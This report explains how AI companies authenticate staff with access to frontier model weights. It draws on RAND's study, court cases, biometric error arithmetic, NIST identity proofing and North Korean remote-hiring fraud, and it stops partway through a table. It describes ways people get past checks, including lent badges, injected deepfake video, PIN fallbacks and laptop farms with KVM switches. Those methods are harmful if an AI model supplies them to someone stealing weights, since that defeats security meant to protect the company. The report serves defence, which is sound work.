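# Authentication methods for insiders with access to frontier model weights

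## Who has access to the weights and what authentication can prove

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. After a company trains such a model, much of what it owns is a set of files containing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Some of the company's staff need access to the weights, or to the systems that produce them, to do their jobs. Security specialists call such people insiders, a term that covers anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, whether or not they mean harm.

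Authentication checks that the person requesting access is the one enrolled under that identity. A company may use passwords, security keys or fingerprint readers to authenticate people at laptops, at doors and again before a sensitive action. A valid login is evidence that the enrolled person, or at least their credential (the password, key or card), is present, but it isn't evidence that the person is loyal. This causes much of the difficulty with insiders, because an employee who decides to steal a model can usually pass every login check without cheating.

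### What weights are and where the copies sit

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, for its study of how to protect weights. It focused on weights rather than training data or source code partly because weights are the product of everything expensive about making a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that expense but would still have to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill, but might be able to infer it from the files. These prices date from 2024, but making a model still costs far more than running a stolen one.

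RAND's other reason was practical. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture and leave with it, and many colleagues need to know it anyway. Weights can't be memorised because they run to terabytes, and moving that much data gives a company a chance to notice.

The weight files are rarely kept in one place. During training, the weights are held in the memory of a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, and the training software periodically saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, so that the run can resume after a failure. A long run produces many checkpoints, and researchers copy some elsewhere to test or train further. When the company puts the finished model into service, it loads the weights onto inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, often in several data centres and sometimes in another company's cloud. There are also backups. Each copy has its own list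 of people who can reach it, and the weights are only as secure as the least protected copy. RAND includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data in its list of 38 routes to stolen weights.

Four groups of staff matter most:

- Researchers open checkpoints to evaluate them, to fine-tune them (train them further on a narrower task) or to study what goes on inside.
- Infrastructure engineers run the training cluster and the inference servers. Their tools can often read anything that passes through those machines.
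- Administrators manage accounts and permissions. An administrator may have no reason ever to open a weight file, yet may be able to grant that permission to someone else, or to reset the credential of a colleague who has it.
- Data-centre technicians handle the servers and drives. Some have no login to the AI company's systems at all and work for a contractor or a cloud provider. For them the relevant check is at the door, and the relevant protection for the data is encryption.

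RAND points out that most uses of the weights do not require free read access to them. A researcher who wants to run tests, for example, can send inputs to the model through a restricted interface and get outputs back. Fewer people therefore need to be able to copy the weights than need to use them, and a company can reduce the number who can copy them without stopping work.

An insider can also alter the weights, or the code and data that produce them, so that the model behaves differently in a situation the insider has chosen. RAND deliberately limited its study to theft and set aside training-data poisoning and the protection of model integrity as separate subjects. Theft requires read access and a way to get terabytes out, while sabotage requires write access and nothing has to leave the building: a few changed lines in the training code may be enough, and the person who submits them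 may never have opened a weight file. Controls that detect large transfers will miss this. A company that authenticates people carefully at the weight store but casually at the code repository has therefore protected itself only against theft.

### From hiring to an open checkpoint

A stranger must pass four checks to reach a model checkpoint, and people often call all four "login". Following an imaginary engineer through the checks helps to tell them apart.

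Before a new employee's first day, the company checks that she is who she claims to be. Someone examines her passport, compares the photograph with her face, and perhaps confirms her past employment. This step, called identity proofing, happens before enrolment and links a real person to a new account. The company then issues her credentials, such as a password and a small hardware key.

An employee authenticates by typing her password and touching her security key. This establishes only that the person at the laptop holds the credentials the company issued to that account, a much narrower claim than identity proofing supports. The company's systems then treat every request from her laptop as hers for some hours. During this period, called a session, they may not check again.

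She then asks to open a checkpoint. The storage system checks her account against a list of permissions and finds that she may read the checkpoint but not change it. This step is authorisation, the decision about what an authenticated person may do. It depends on authentication, because even a correct list of permissions would let an impostor using her account read the checkpoint.

The last step is monitoring. Software records which account opened the file, from which machine, and how much data moved. A security analyst or an automatic rule then compares the record with ordinary work. Someone should investigate if, for example, an employee's account reads forty checkpoints at three in the morning.

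An error at any stage carries over into the next. If the company hires an impostor with a borrowed passport, authentication will correctly confirm that the person logging in is the person who enrolled, but every log entry will have the wrong name. If permissions are too broad, many people could take the file, and even flawless authentication can only provide an accurate list of them.

### Three kinds of factor

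A person can offer three kinds of evidence at login, called factors. A knowledge factor is something the person knows, such as a password or PIN. A possession factor is a physical object the person must have with them, such as a security key or smart card. A biometric factor is a trait of the person's body or behaviour, such as a fingerprint, iris or typing rhythm.

Passwords, security keys and fingerprints differ in how they can be shared or stolen, and for insiders that matters more than how hard they are to guess. An employee who tells a friend a password, or has it stolen, can still use it and may not suspect a theft. A security key is a single physical object, so its owner will notice a theft sooner or later, but can still lend it to someone. To lend a fingerprint, an employee has to turn up in person or help someone make a copy. However, a company can't issue a new fingerprint if one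 is copied, whereas it can replace a lost key the same day.

Multi-factor authentication requires at least two factors of different kinds. A password and a PIN are the same kind, and an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing one will probably get the other.

### Four insider threats

What authentication can achieve depends on who is at the keyboard and why. Four situations cover most of the ground.

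An outsider who obtains an employee's credential gains all of that employee's permissions, and so has an insider's access without strictly being one. RAND lists several ways to do this: tricking the employee, cracking the password, finding a credential that someone has left exposed, and expanding limited access into broader permissions. Authentication exists to stop this threat, and in principle it can, by requiring something at login that the thief cannot copy or relay. Even then, a thief can avoid the check by taking over a session after login. The thief may also find another way in with a weaker login, which is on RAND's list too.

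A person can get hired under a false identity, as North Korean IT workers have done at many Western companies. Authentication cannot stop this, because the impostor is the enrolled person and every login is genuine. The defence is identity proofing before enrolment. RAND's nearest category, "candidate placement", is broader because it covers any attacker's planting of someone among the job applicants. A state can also place a candidate who applies under their real name with real qualifications, and identity proofing will correctly pass that candidate.

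An employee may let someone else use their access as a favour, for money or under threat. If the employee hands over a password or card and stays away, a biometric check can in principle stop the other person, whose biometrics won't match. But if an extortionist makes the employee log in personally, every authentication factor is valid and the system cannot detect the coercion. Only a control that goes beyond verifying identity helps in that case, such as requiring a second person to approve the action.

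A *willing insider* misuses their own credential, staying within their permissions or going slightly beyond them. Authentication cannot stop this even in principle, but a strong login ties the action to one person and makes it hard to blame a stolen password afterwards. This may deter some insiders, and it helps investigators with the rest. Access limits, monitoring and second approvals also depend on authentication. For example, a rule that two people must approve an action fails if one person can log in as both.

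These categories overlap. An employee who takes a bribe to lend a card is also a willing insider, and an extorted one may later start to cooperate. But sorting cases this way prevents the common mistake of strengthening authentication to stop people who already have authorized access. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort, but they agreed much less on how feasible methods such as bribery, extortion and candidate placement are.

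Many discussions of weight security use RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the protection needed to withstand one class of attacker and has its own list of controls. SL1 is meant to hold against amateurs, SL2 against professionals who take easy opportunities, SL3 against criminal groups and individual insiders such as disgruntled employees, SL4 against the standard operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The classes are cumulative, so a state at the top of the scale can do everything a criminal group can, including recruiting an insider. RAND's experts scored how feasible each route of attack is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then generally placed a protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant attack. The levels therefore rest on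 structured expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often a company at SL3 keeps out the attackers that level is meant to stop.

### Three cases

Three legal cases illustrate these threats, though none involves a proven theft of weights. RAND warns that publicly known attacks are only a subset of those that take place, so these three detected cases are weak evidence of how common each threat is.

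Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the company's AI supercomputers. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the prosecution case in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In a 2025 indictment, prosecutors counted more than 1,000 unique files. They concerned Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of those chips into one machine, and a networking component. This information helps in training a model but does not include the model itself. Prosecutors also said that while still at Google, Ding negotiated with one Chinese company and founded another without telling Google about either.

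A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

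Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' allegation that an intern used Ding's Google identification card several times to make him seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting his company. None of the fourteen counts was for misuse of a badge, so the verdict does not settle whether this happened. If it did, the intern got past a card reader with a lent credential, because the reader checks only the card. A fingerprint reader at the same door would have stopped him or her. But prosecutors said the badge was used to hide Ding's absence. A willing insider made the uploads, and no door reader would have prevented them.

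The case against Xuechen Li, an engineer who worked on the chatbot Grok at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is at a much earlier stage. In its *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August 2025, xAI sued him for breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data and fraud. According to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* (2025), xAI alleges that Li, one of its first 20 employees, had broad access to its most sensitive technology and copied confidential data to personal devices on 25 July 2025, days before he resigned. By then, xAI says, he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold $7 million of xAI stock.

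Judge Rita Lin soon granted a temporary order barring Li from communicating with anyone at OpenAI about generative AI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). xAI also sued OpenAI separately. Lin dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). The dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI cannot bring the same claims again, according to Chen's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* (2026). Neither ruling decided whether Li copied the data. If xAI's account is right, he was a willing insider whose logins were all valid, and login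 checks do not examine the warning signs in his case (a stock sale, a new job and the copying of a large amount of data).

In the third case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025, on 9 October. Prosecutors say in their complaint that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The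 Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial is set for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* (The Times of Israel), citing the New York Times, quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Prosecutors had said the week before that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing they described 540 recordings on one of his devices,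 dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and said that his computer contained trade-secret material, but no court has yet tested any of these claims.

If the allegation is true, Alfozan was a willing insider too, but one who went beyond his permissions. OpenAI knew who he was. The important question was whether anything at the conference-room door enforced the rule against him entering, which is a matter of authorisation. The recorder also needed no login. RAND lists both eavesdropping and planted devices as routes to the weights, because people in meeting rooms talk about how the systems work and who can reach them.

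## How errors in identity checks are measured and combined

A password or a security key's cryptographic reply is either right or wrong. Biometric checks are less clear-cut because two scans of the same finger are never identical. The finger may be wet or land on the sensor at a different angle. Whoever sets up the system has to choose how much difference to tolerate, and with almost any choice the system will sometimes reject the right person and sometimes accept the wrong one.

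### Scores and thresholds

When an employee enrols, a sensor scans her finger, and software extracts the print's distinctive features and stores them as her reference. Each time she comes back, the software extracts the features from a new scan and compares them with the reference. The more alike the two are, the higher the score it assigns. If the score exceeds a threshold that the vendor or the company has set, the system declares a match.

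Testers measure errors by running many comparisons whose correct answers they already know. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own record that the system wrongly rejects. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. A system that rejected everybody would have an FMR of zero, so neither rate is very informative alone. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, requires testers to report both rates at the same thresholds.

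A detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the FMR on the horizontal axis and the FNMR on the vertical axis for every threshold. A buyer can pick the highest FMR the company will accept and read off how often staff will have to try again. If two products' curves cross, one product is better at lenient thresholds and the other at strict ones.

Vendors and researchers often quote a single number, the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent. At that threshold, a system with an EER of 1% would accept one impostor in a hundred, which is too many for guarding model weights. The EER also doesn't show how the error rates change at higher thresholds.

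Two systems with the same EER can perform very differently at a stricter threshold. Suppose two systems both have an EER of 1% and their scores follow bell curves. The standard deviation of genuine users' scores is twice that of impostors' scores in system A, and half that of impostors' scores in system B. If the company raises both thresholds until the FMR is 1 in 10,000, system A rejects genuine users about 5% of the time, which staff might tolerate, but system B rejects them about 68% of the time. Genuine scores in B are so close together that a modest rise in the threshold puts most of them below it. ISO/IEC now deprecates the EER and similar one-number summaries.

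### From one comparison to a whole login

The FMR and FNMR describe single comparisons between usable scans. Whether a door opens for an employee also depends on whether the sensor gets a usable scan and how many tries the system allows. Testers therefore also measure whole transactions, each of which runs from a person's claim of identity to the system's final decision. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine claims that the system rejects, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of false claims that it accepts.

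If a transaction allows only one try, ISO/IEC relates the rates as follows, where FTA is the failure-to-acquire rate, the share of tries that yield no usable scan:

FRR = FTA + FNMR × (1 − FTA)

FAR = FMR × (1 − FTA)

With a failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) of 2% and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%, a system wrongly rejects almost 3% of genuine attempts. Allowing more attempts lowers the false rejection rate (FRR) and raises the false acceptance rate (FAR). The size of these changes can't be calculated from single-attempt rates alone, because an employee with a worn fingertip who fails once will probably fail again. ISO/IEC therefore requires testers to measure multi-attempt transactions directly.

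The failure-to-enrol rate is the share of enrolments that produce no working reference, because the person lacks the trait, their scans are too poor, or they can't reliably match the reference they have just created. The FMR and FNMR exclude these people, so a vendor can improve both figures by being stricter about whom it enrols. If 2% of staff can't enrol, and a tester counts each of their logins as a rejection, the 3% in the example above becomes almost 5%. At a company with 200 authorised staff, 2% is four people, who all need another way to authenticate.

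When reading product claims, it matters whether an error rate applies to a comparison or a transaction. In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency NIST requires an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends an FNMR below 5%. An earlier version required only 1 in 1,000, and Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the change to better technology. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login devices, also uses 1 in 10,000 in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), but applies it to the FAR of a transaction, which may include several tries. The FIDO requirement is therefore stricter for any device that allows more than one try per transaction.

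### Impostors who make no effort

Testers usually measure the false match rate (FMR) by comparing one volunteer's ordinary scan with another volunteer's record. They call this a zero-effort impostor attempt because nobody is trying to deceive the system. It resembles an employee idly putting a thumb on the sensor of a colleague's phone, rather than someone using a copy they made of the colleague's thumbprint.

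The ISO/IEC standard excludes deliberate attempts to subvert a system. The FIDO Alliance notes that the FAR gives no information about how a device behaves under a dedicated attack, and NIST cites the same gap as one reason for not accepting a biometric on its own. An FMR of 1 in 10,000 therefore does not mean that a determined attacker has one chance in 10,000. Fakes need separate tests with their own error measures.

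The FMR varies between pairs of people, so an attacker can have a better-than-average chance of a false match even without a fake. ISO/IEC cites research on voice recognition by Doddington and colleagues, who called people whose records attract false matches "lambs" and people who often match others "wolves". Face recognition systems confuse relatives more often than strangers, and people close in age more often than people far apart in age. An outsider with a stolen phone can only impersonate its owner, whereas an insider knows the staff and may be able to choose whom to impersonate. NIST partly addresses this by requiring the 1 in 10,000 rate in every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance, but the rate can still vary between individuals within a group.

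A lower FMR does nothing against a willing insider, who counts as a genuine user.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. A company has 200 staff authorised to work with model weights, and each of them goes through 12 fingerprint checks a day. The readers have a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1% and a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, and every scan is usable.

The staff make 2,400 checks a day, and the readers wrongly reject about 1% of them, or 24. Most people will try again. At NIST's recommended ceiling of 5%, there would be 120 wrong rejections a day, and staff would soon ask for another way to get in. Rechecking people during a session would add more wrong rejections.

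Now suppose that an impostor steals an employee's badge and tries her door. The badge tells the reader whose record to use, so the reader makes a one-to-one comparison. If the impostor gets five tries and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000.

Five tries with the same finger aren't really independent. An impostor whose finger looks nothing like the employee's will fail all five times, while one whose finger happens to resemble hers may succeed on the first. Using a different finger each time comes closer to the independence that the calculation assumes. Either way, the limit on tries matters. NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system also detects fakes to NIST's standard. After that, it requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try and a complete stop at 50 failures, or 100 with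 fake detection. If the tries were independent, an impostor would have about a 0.5% chance of success over 50 tries and 1% over 100.

Some companies prefer doors that open to a finger alone, without a badge. The reader then has to search every record, which makes it a one-to-many comparison. For N records, the chance that an impostor matches at least one is

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

With 200 records, an impostor has about a 2% chance of a false match on a single try, roughly 200 times the one-to-one risk. Five independent tries would raise it to almost 10%. The single-try risk is higher because the impostor can match any of the 200 records instead of one particular person's, even though the reader is just as accurate.

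A one-to-many reader can also confuse one employee with another. It compares each genuine scan with the records of 199 colleagues, so in about 47 of the day's 2,400 checks, at least one colleague's record would also clear the threshold. The door should still open, but the log may record the wrong person unless the software reliably picks the best match. Such errors would make the log much less useful for tracing a willing insider.

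This formula also depends on independence. ISO/IEC found it roughly right for a face recognition system tested with between 16,000 and 691,282 records, but warns that it can fail when the software doesn't compare each record separately, as in some fast search methods. The same arithmetic applies when a phone accepts any of several enrolled fingers, so enrolling two fingers roughly doubles the FAR. The FIDO Alliance requires the combined rate to stay at or below 1 in 10,000, so a vendor that lets people enrol four fingers needs a rate of about 1 in 40,000 for each.

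### Combining two factors

A company that uses two factors can require both or accept either. Here a₁ and a₂ are the chances that an impostor gets past each factor, and r₁ and r₂ are the chances that each factor rejects the genuine user. The last two columns show the results for an illustrative fingerprint reader and iris reader, each with a FAR of 1 in 10,000 and an FRR of 1%.

| Rule | Impostor gets in | Genuine user rejected | Impostor, example | Genuine user, example |
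|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | a₁ × a₂ | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | 1 in 100 million | 1.99% |
| Either accepted | 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) | r₁ × r₂ | about 1 in 5,000 | 0.01% |

Requiring both makes life much harder for impostors and slightly harder for staff. Accepting either does the reverse.

The figure of 1 in 100 million holds only if getting past one factor doesn't make getting past the other more likely. Suppose a thief has a 1 in 100 chance of stealing an employee's security key in a given year, and the same chance of stealing her phone. If the thefts were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1 in 10,000. But if she always carries the key and the phone in one bag, whoever takes the bag has both, so the chance is still 1 in 100 and the second factor adds no protection against this thief. Whether or not the factors are independent, the chance of defeating both is the chance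 of defeating the first multiplied by the chance of defeating the second *given that the first has already been defeated*.

Combining factors of different kinds, such as a phone and a fingerprint, helps against thieves because the same theft rarely yields both. It can, though, since a stolen phone may well have the owner's fingerprints on it. Coercion is the extreme case of factors failing together, because an extortionist gets every factor at once.

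False rejections of genuine users can also be correlated. Wet hands might cause two fingerprint readers to reject the same person, so accepting a match on either would help fewer people than the table suggests. Some products scan the face first and ask for a fingerprint only if the face scan fails. For these, the FIDO Alliance has the laboratory measure errors in the final decision directly, which avoids having to assume that the two checks fail independently.

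### The fallback

Every biometric system needs another login method for people who can't enrol and for times when the sensor doesn't work. NIST requires organisations to always offer a non-biometric option. This is the table's "either accepted" rule, even if the company considers the alternative an exception, because an attacker can choose the alternative or fail the biometric check on purpose until the system offers it.

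Suppose a thief steals a security key that unlocks with a fingerprint or, if that fails, a PIN. Five independent tries at the fingerprint give the thief a 0.05% chance of unlocking it. NIST requires such a PIN to have at least four characters, which may all be digits, and allows no more than ten consecutive wrong entries. Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN succeed 0.1% of the time. Together the two routes give the thief about a 0.15% chance, which a perfect fingerprint sensor would reduce only to 0.1%.

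People rarely choose PINs at random, and colleagues can watch each other type. A thief who has seen an employee enter her PIN has a close to 100% chance of getting in, however good the biometric sensor is. The combined risk is at least as high as that of the weakest route. Expensive iris scanners therefore add little protection if a convincing caller can persuade the help desk to reset a login.

At 24 false rejections a day, staff get used to the fallback check and colleagues stop noticing when someone uses it. A very strict threshold can therefore push people towards this weaker check.

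### How much testing a claim needs

A test with no false matches only sets an upper limit on the FMR. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than this. This is called the rule of three. With 300 error-free comparisons, for example, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is about 1% or less.

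To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs 30,000 independent comparisons between different people with no false matches. For the comparisons to be fully independent, no volunteer can appear in more than one pair, so the test would need 60,000 people. Estimating the rate takes more comparisons than putting a ceiling on it. Under the rule of 30, which ISO/IEC also gives, a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, getting 30 errors takes about 300,000 comparisons.

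Testers of fingerprint readers compare every volunteer with every other, because using each person in only one pair would take about 60,000 people. The FIDO Alliance asks for at least 245 test subjects in its larger tests, and 245 subjects form 29,890 pairs, almost exactly the number the rule of three requires. But these pairs overlap. Each volunteer appears in 244 of them, so one person whose fingerprints resemble many other people's can cause many false matches. ISO/IEC considers cross-comparison an efficient use of volunteers, but warns that the rules of three and 30 overstate how much confidence a biometric test deserves. It treats the number of people as more important than the number of comparisons.

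FIDO's test is weaker than the pair count suggests in two other ways. It requires 80% confidence rather than 95%, and it lets a laboratory count up to four fingers of one person as different test subjects, whereas ISO/IEC says that extra enrolments from the same person do not count as different people for statistical purposes. FIDO's table of certification levels also requires only 25 subjects and a laboratory-tested FAR of 1% for the two basic levels. The figure of 1 in 10,000 for those levels comes from the vendor's own test data, which the laboratory reviews. The table requires the 245-subject test only for the levels marked "plus", although the document's text on false acceptance applies the strict requirement to both versions of level 2. A buyer would do well to ask for the test report as well as the certificate.

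The standard *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* explains how to extrapolate FMRs from small samples by fitting extreme-value models, which describe how often unusually high scores occur. This requires fewer volunteers, but the estimate depends on whether the model fits scores too rare to appear in the test.

Even a large test may not predict how a biometric reader will perform at a particular company. ISO/IEC distinguishes tests of software on stored scans, tests of complete systems with volunteers in a simulated setting, and tests of installed systems in daily use. Tests on stored scans allow repeatable comparisons between products but miss much of what goes wrong at the sensor. People also become harder to match as their enrolment scans age, so a test that checks volunteers an hour after enrolment will probably underestimate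 how often staff are falsely rejected two years later.

The company in the worked example could measure false rejections itself far more easily than false acceptances. Its readers would produce 30 false rejections in less than two days, and staff would complain about them. But its 200 employees form only 19,900 pairs, so even comparing every pair and finding no false matches could not support a claimed false match rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Daily use would not reveal the rate either, because when a reader falsely accepts an impostor, the log shows an ordinary login by the employee whose record matched.

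## Confirming identity at hiring and when access is restored

The error rates so far apply only if the company enrolled the right person. A company ties a person to an account when it hires them, and again when someone who has lost a key or changed phones asks to get back in. An attacker who deceives the company at either point gets a genuine credential.

### From a passport to a working key

NIST's guidelines cover identity proofing in a separate volume, SP 800-63A-4, which divides the process into resolution, validation, verification and enrolment. NIST wrote it for US federal agencies and the services that issue logins, but private companies may follow it voluntarily. An AI company that issues its own staff credentials acts as such a service.

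Resolution means collecting enough documents and personal details, usually a name, date of birth, address and government-issued ID number, to single out one real person. NIST grades evidence of identity as fair, strong or superior. A bank or mobile phone account can count as fair. Strong evidence must carry a photograph or other biometric of its owner, and its issuer must be subject to regular public oversight. Superior evidence also contains data digitally signed by the issuer, such as the data on an electronic passport's chip.

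In the validation step, the company checks that the document is genuine and that the details on it are correct. Trained staff can examine the document, software can scan it, or an electronic reader can check its digital signature. The company then compares the details with the issuer's records or with another source that draws on those records. A driving licence, for example, should match the issuing state's records.

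Verification links the document to the person presenting it. Usually a trained agent or face recognition software compares the applicant's face with the photograph on the document. The software must meet the same false match limit as at login and have a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. The company can instead send a code to an address it has confirmed, but this is weaker because relatives and housemates can intercept post. NIST forbids using personal questions to verify identity.

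At enrolment, the company opens the account, stores any biometric it will use later and issues the first authenticator, such as a security key. If it issues the key in a later session, it needs to confirm that the same person has come back. Even at its lowest assurance level, NIST requires either a one-time code from the first session or a comparison with a biometric taken then. The company must also send a notice to a confirmed address so that someone whose identity has been stolen can object.

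### Assurance levels and remote proofing

NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IALs), each of which builds on the one below.

| Level | Evidence | Where proofing happens | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One document or account | Remotely or on site, with or without an agent | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, stolen personal details |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong item, two strong items, or one superior item | Remotely or on site, with or without an agent | Basic forgery, stolen documents, targeted deception |
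| IAL3 | At least as strict as IAL2, plus a biometric taken from the applicant | On site, with a trained agent | Advanced forgery and deception, later denial of having enrolled |

IAL2 allows remote identity proofing, so a company can hire an engineer it has never met. The main weakness of remote proofing is that the applicant controls the camera, the computer and the room. An attacker can bypass the camera and feed a prepared or altered video into the software, which NIST calls an injection attack. Generative AI has made such videos easier to produce.

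NIST requires companies that verify identities remotely to check for virtual cameras and signs of manipulation. Agents on a live call must also ask the applicant to do unpredictable things, such as pass an object in front of their face, because this can disrupt a synthetic image. NIST concedes that capturing documents live and detecting fakes can't stop every attack of this kind. In a related attack, which can also happen at login, someone holds a mask or other fake up to a real sensor.

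In on-site identity proofing, the company controls the equipment, and an agent can handle the passport and look for a mask or false fingertip. The agent may instead work by video link to a kiosk on the company's premises. These safeguards don't help if the agent is part of the fraud, so NIST requires controls against collusion by anyone who can influence a proofing decision.

IAL3 would be too expensive for many online services, but an AI company may have only a few hundred people with access to its weights. A supervised visit for each of them costs little compared with training a model.

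### How often forgeries and fake faces get through

NIST allows document-scanning software to accept up to 10% of forged documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. If an applicant sends forgeries to ten companies whose software only just meets the limit for forgeries, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one company accepts a forgery is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. These limits don't apply to digital signatures, which a forger can't produce without the issuer's secret key. A company can therefore avoid relying on a scan of the printed page by reading the signed data on a passport's chip.

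Remote face checks must let through fewer than 7% of impostors' attempts with a fake. Many impostors have to beat only one of the two checks, so multiplying this limit by the 10% for documents, which gives less than 1%, understates their chance of success. Someone who puts their own photograph on a forged licence will match it, so only the document check can catch them. Someone with a stolen but genuine licence will pass the document check and has to beat only the face comparison. Comparing the applicant with the photograph in the issuer's records also catches the impostor with the forged licence.

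Human checks can be even less reliable. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. Those with more experience did no better, though some officers were very accurate. NIST requires agents who compare faces to have training and yearly assessments, and these results suggest that the assessments matter more than the training.

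People are also poor at recognising synthetic video. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled results from 56 papers and found that people judged videos correctly about 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It is hard to say how well this predicts performance in a job interview. An interviewer can ask the candidate to turn sideways, which someone watching a recording can't do, but people in an experiment know to look for fakes and interviewers may not.

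Detection software needs testing against the fakes that attackers currently use. NIST requires proofing services to test their software against available forgeries and to tell client organisations, on request, which kinds they used and how many the software missed. A company that buys remote proofing should ask for both, because software that catches most old fakes may still miss new ones.

### North Korean IT workers

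The best-documented attack on remote hiring comes from North Korea, whose IT workers take jobs at Western companies under other people's names to earn money for the government. In one scheme, two New Jersey men and their associates used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get these workers jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026). The men were sentenced to 108 and 92 months in prison.

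Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv sold stolen American identities to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*. A stolen identity passes many checks on personal details because the name, date of birth and government number all belong to a real person.

In January 2025 the FBI warned that North Korean applicants were using face-swapping software in video interviews. They also pay Americans to attend interviews, appear on camera and verify false identities, according to an FBI notice described in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). The FBI said the workers "strategically target those under financial stress". Deepfake detection won't catch an accomplice who appears live, because the video hasn't been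 manipulated.

After the hire, the company ships a laptop to an American address. Matthew Knoot of Nashville received laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real person whose identity the group had stolen, and installed remote-desktop software on them. This let a worker in China appear to be working from Knoot's home, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (2026). Investigators call such a home a laptop farm. Christina Chapman ran another, where she labelled each laptop with the company that sent it and the stolen identity used to get the job, Fortune (2025) reported. She also filled out identity forms for the workers.

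Some hosts, including those in the New Jersey scheme, connect the laptops to KVM switches, devices that relay keyboard, video and mouse signals over a distance. These are harder to detect than remote-desktop software because the laptop may register only an ordinary keyboard and screen. Requiring a security key doesn't stop the remote worker from logging in, because the host can touch the key each time.

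The following table sets out what each deception gets past and which checks could expose it.

| Deception | What it gets past | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
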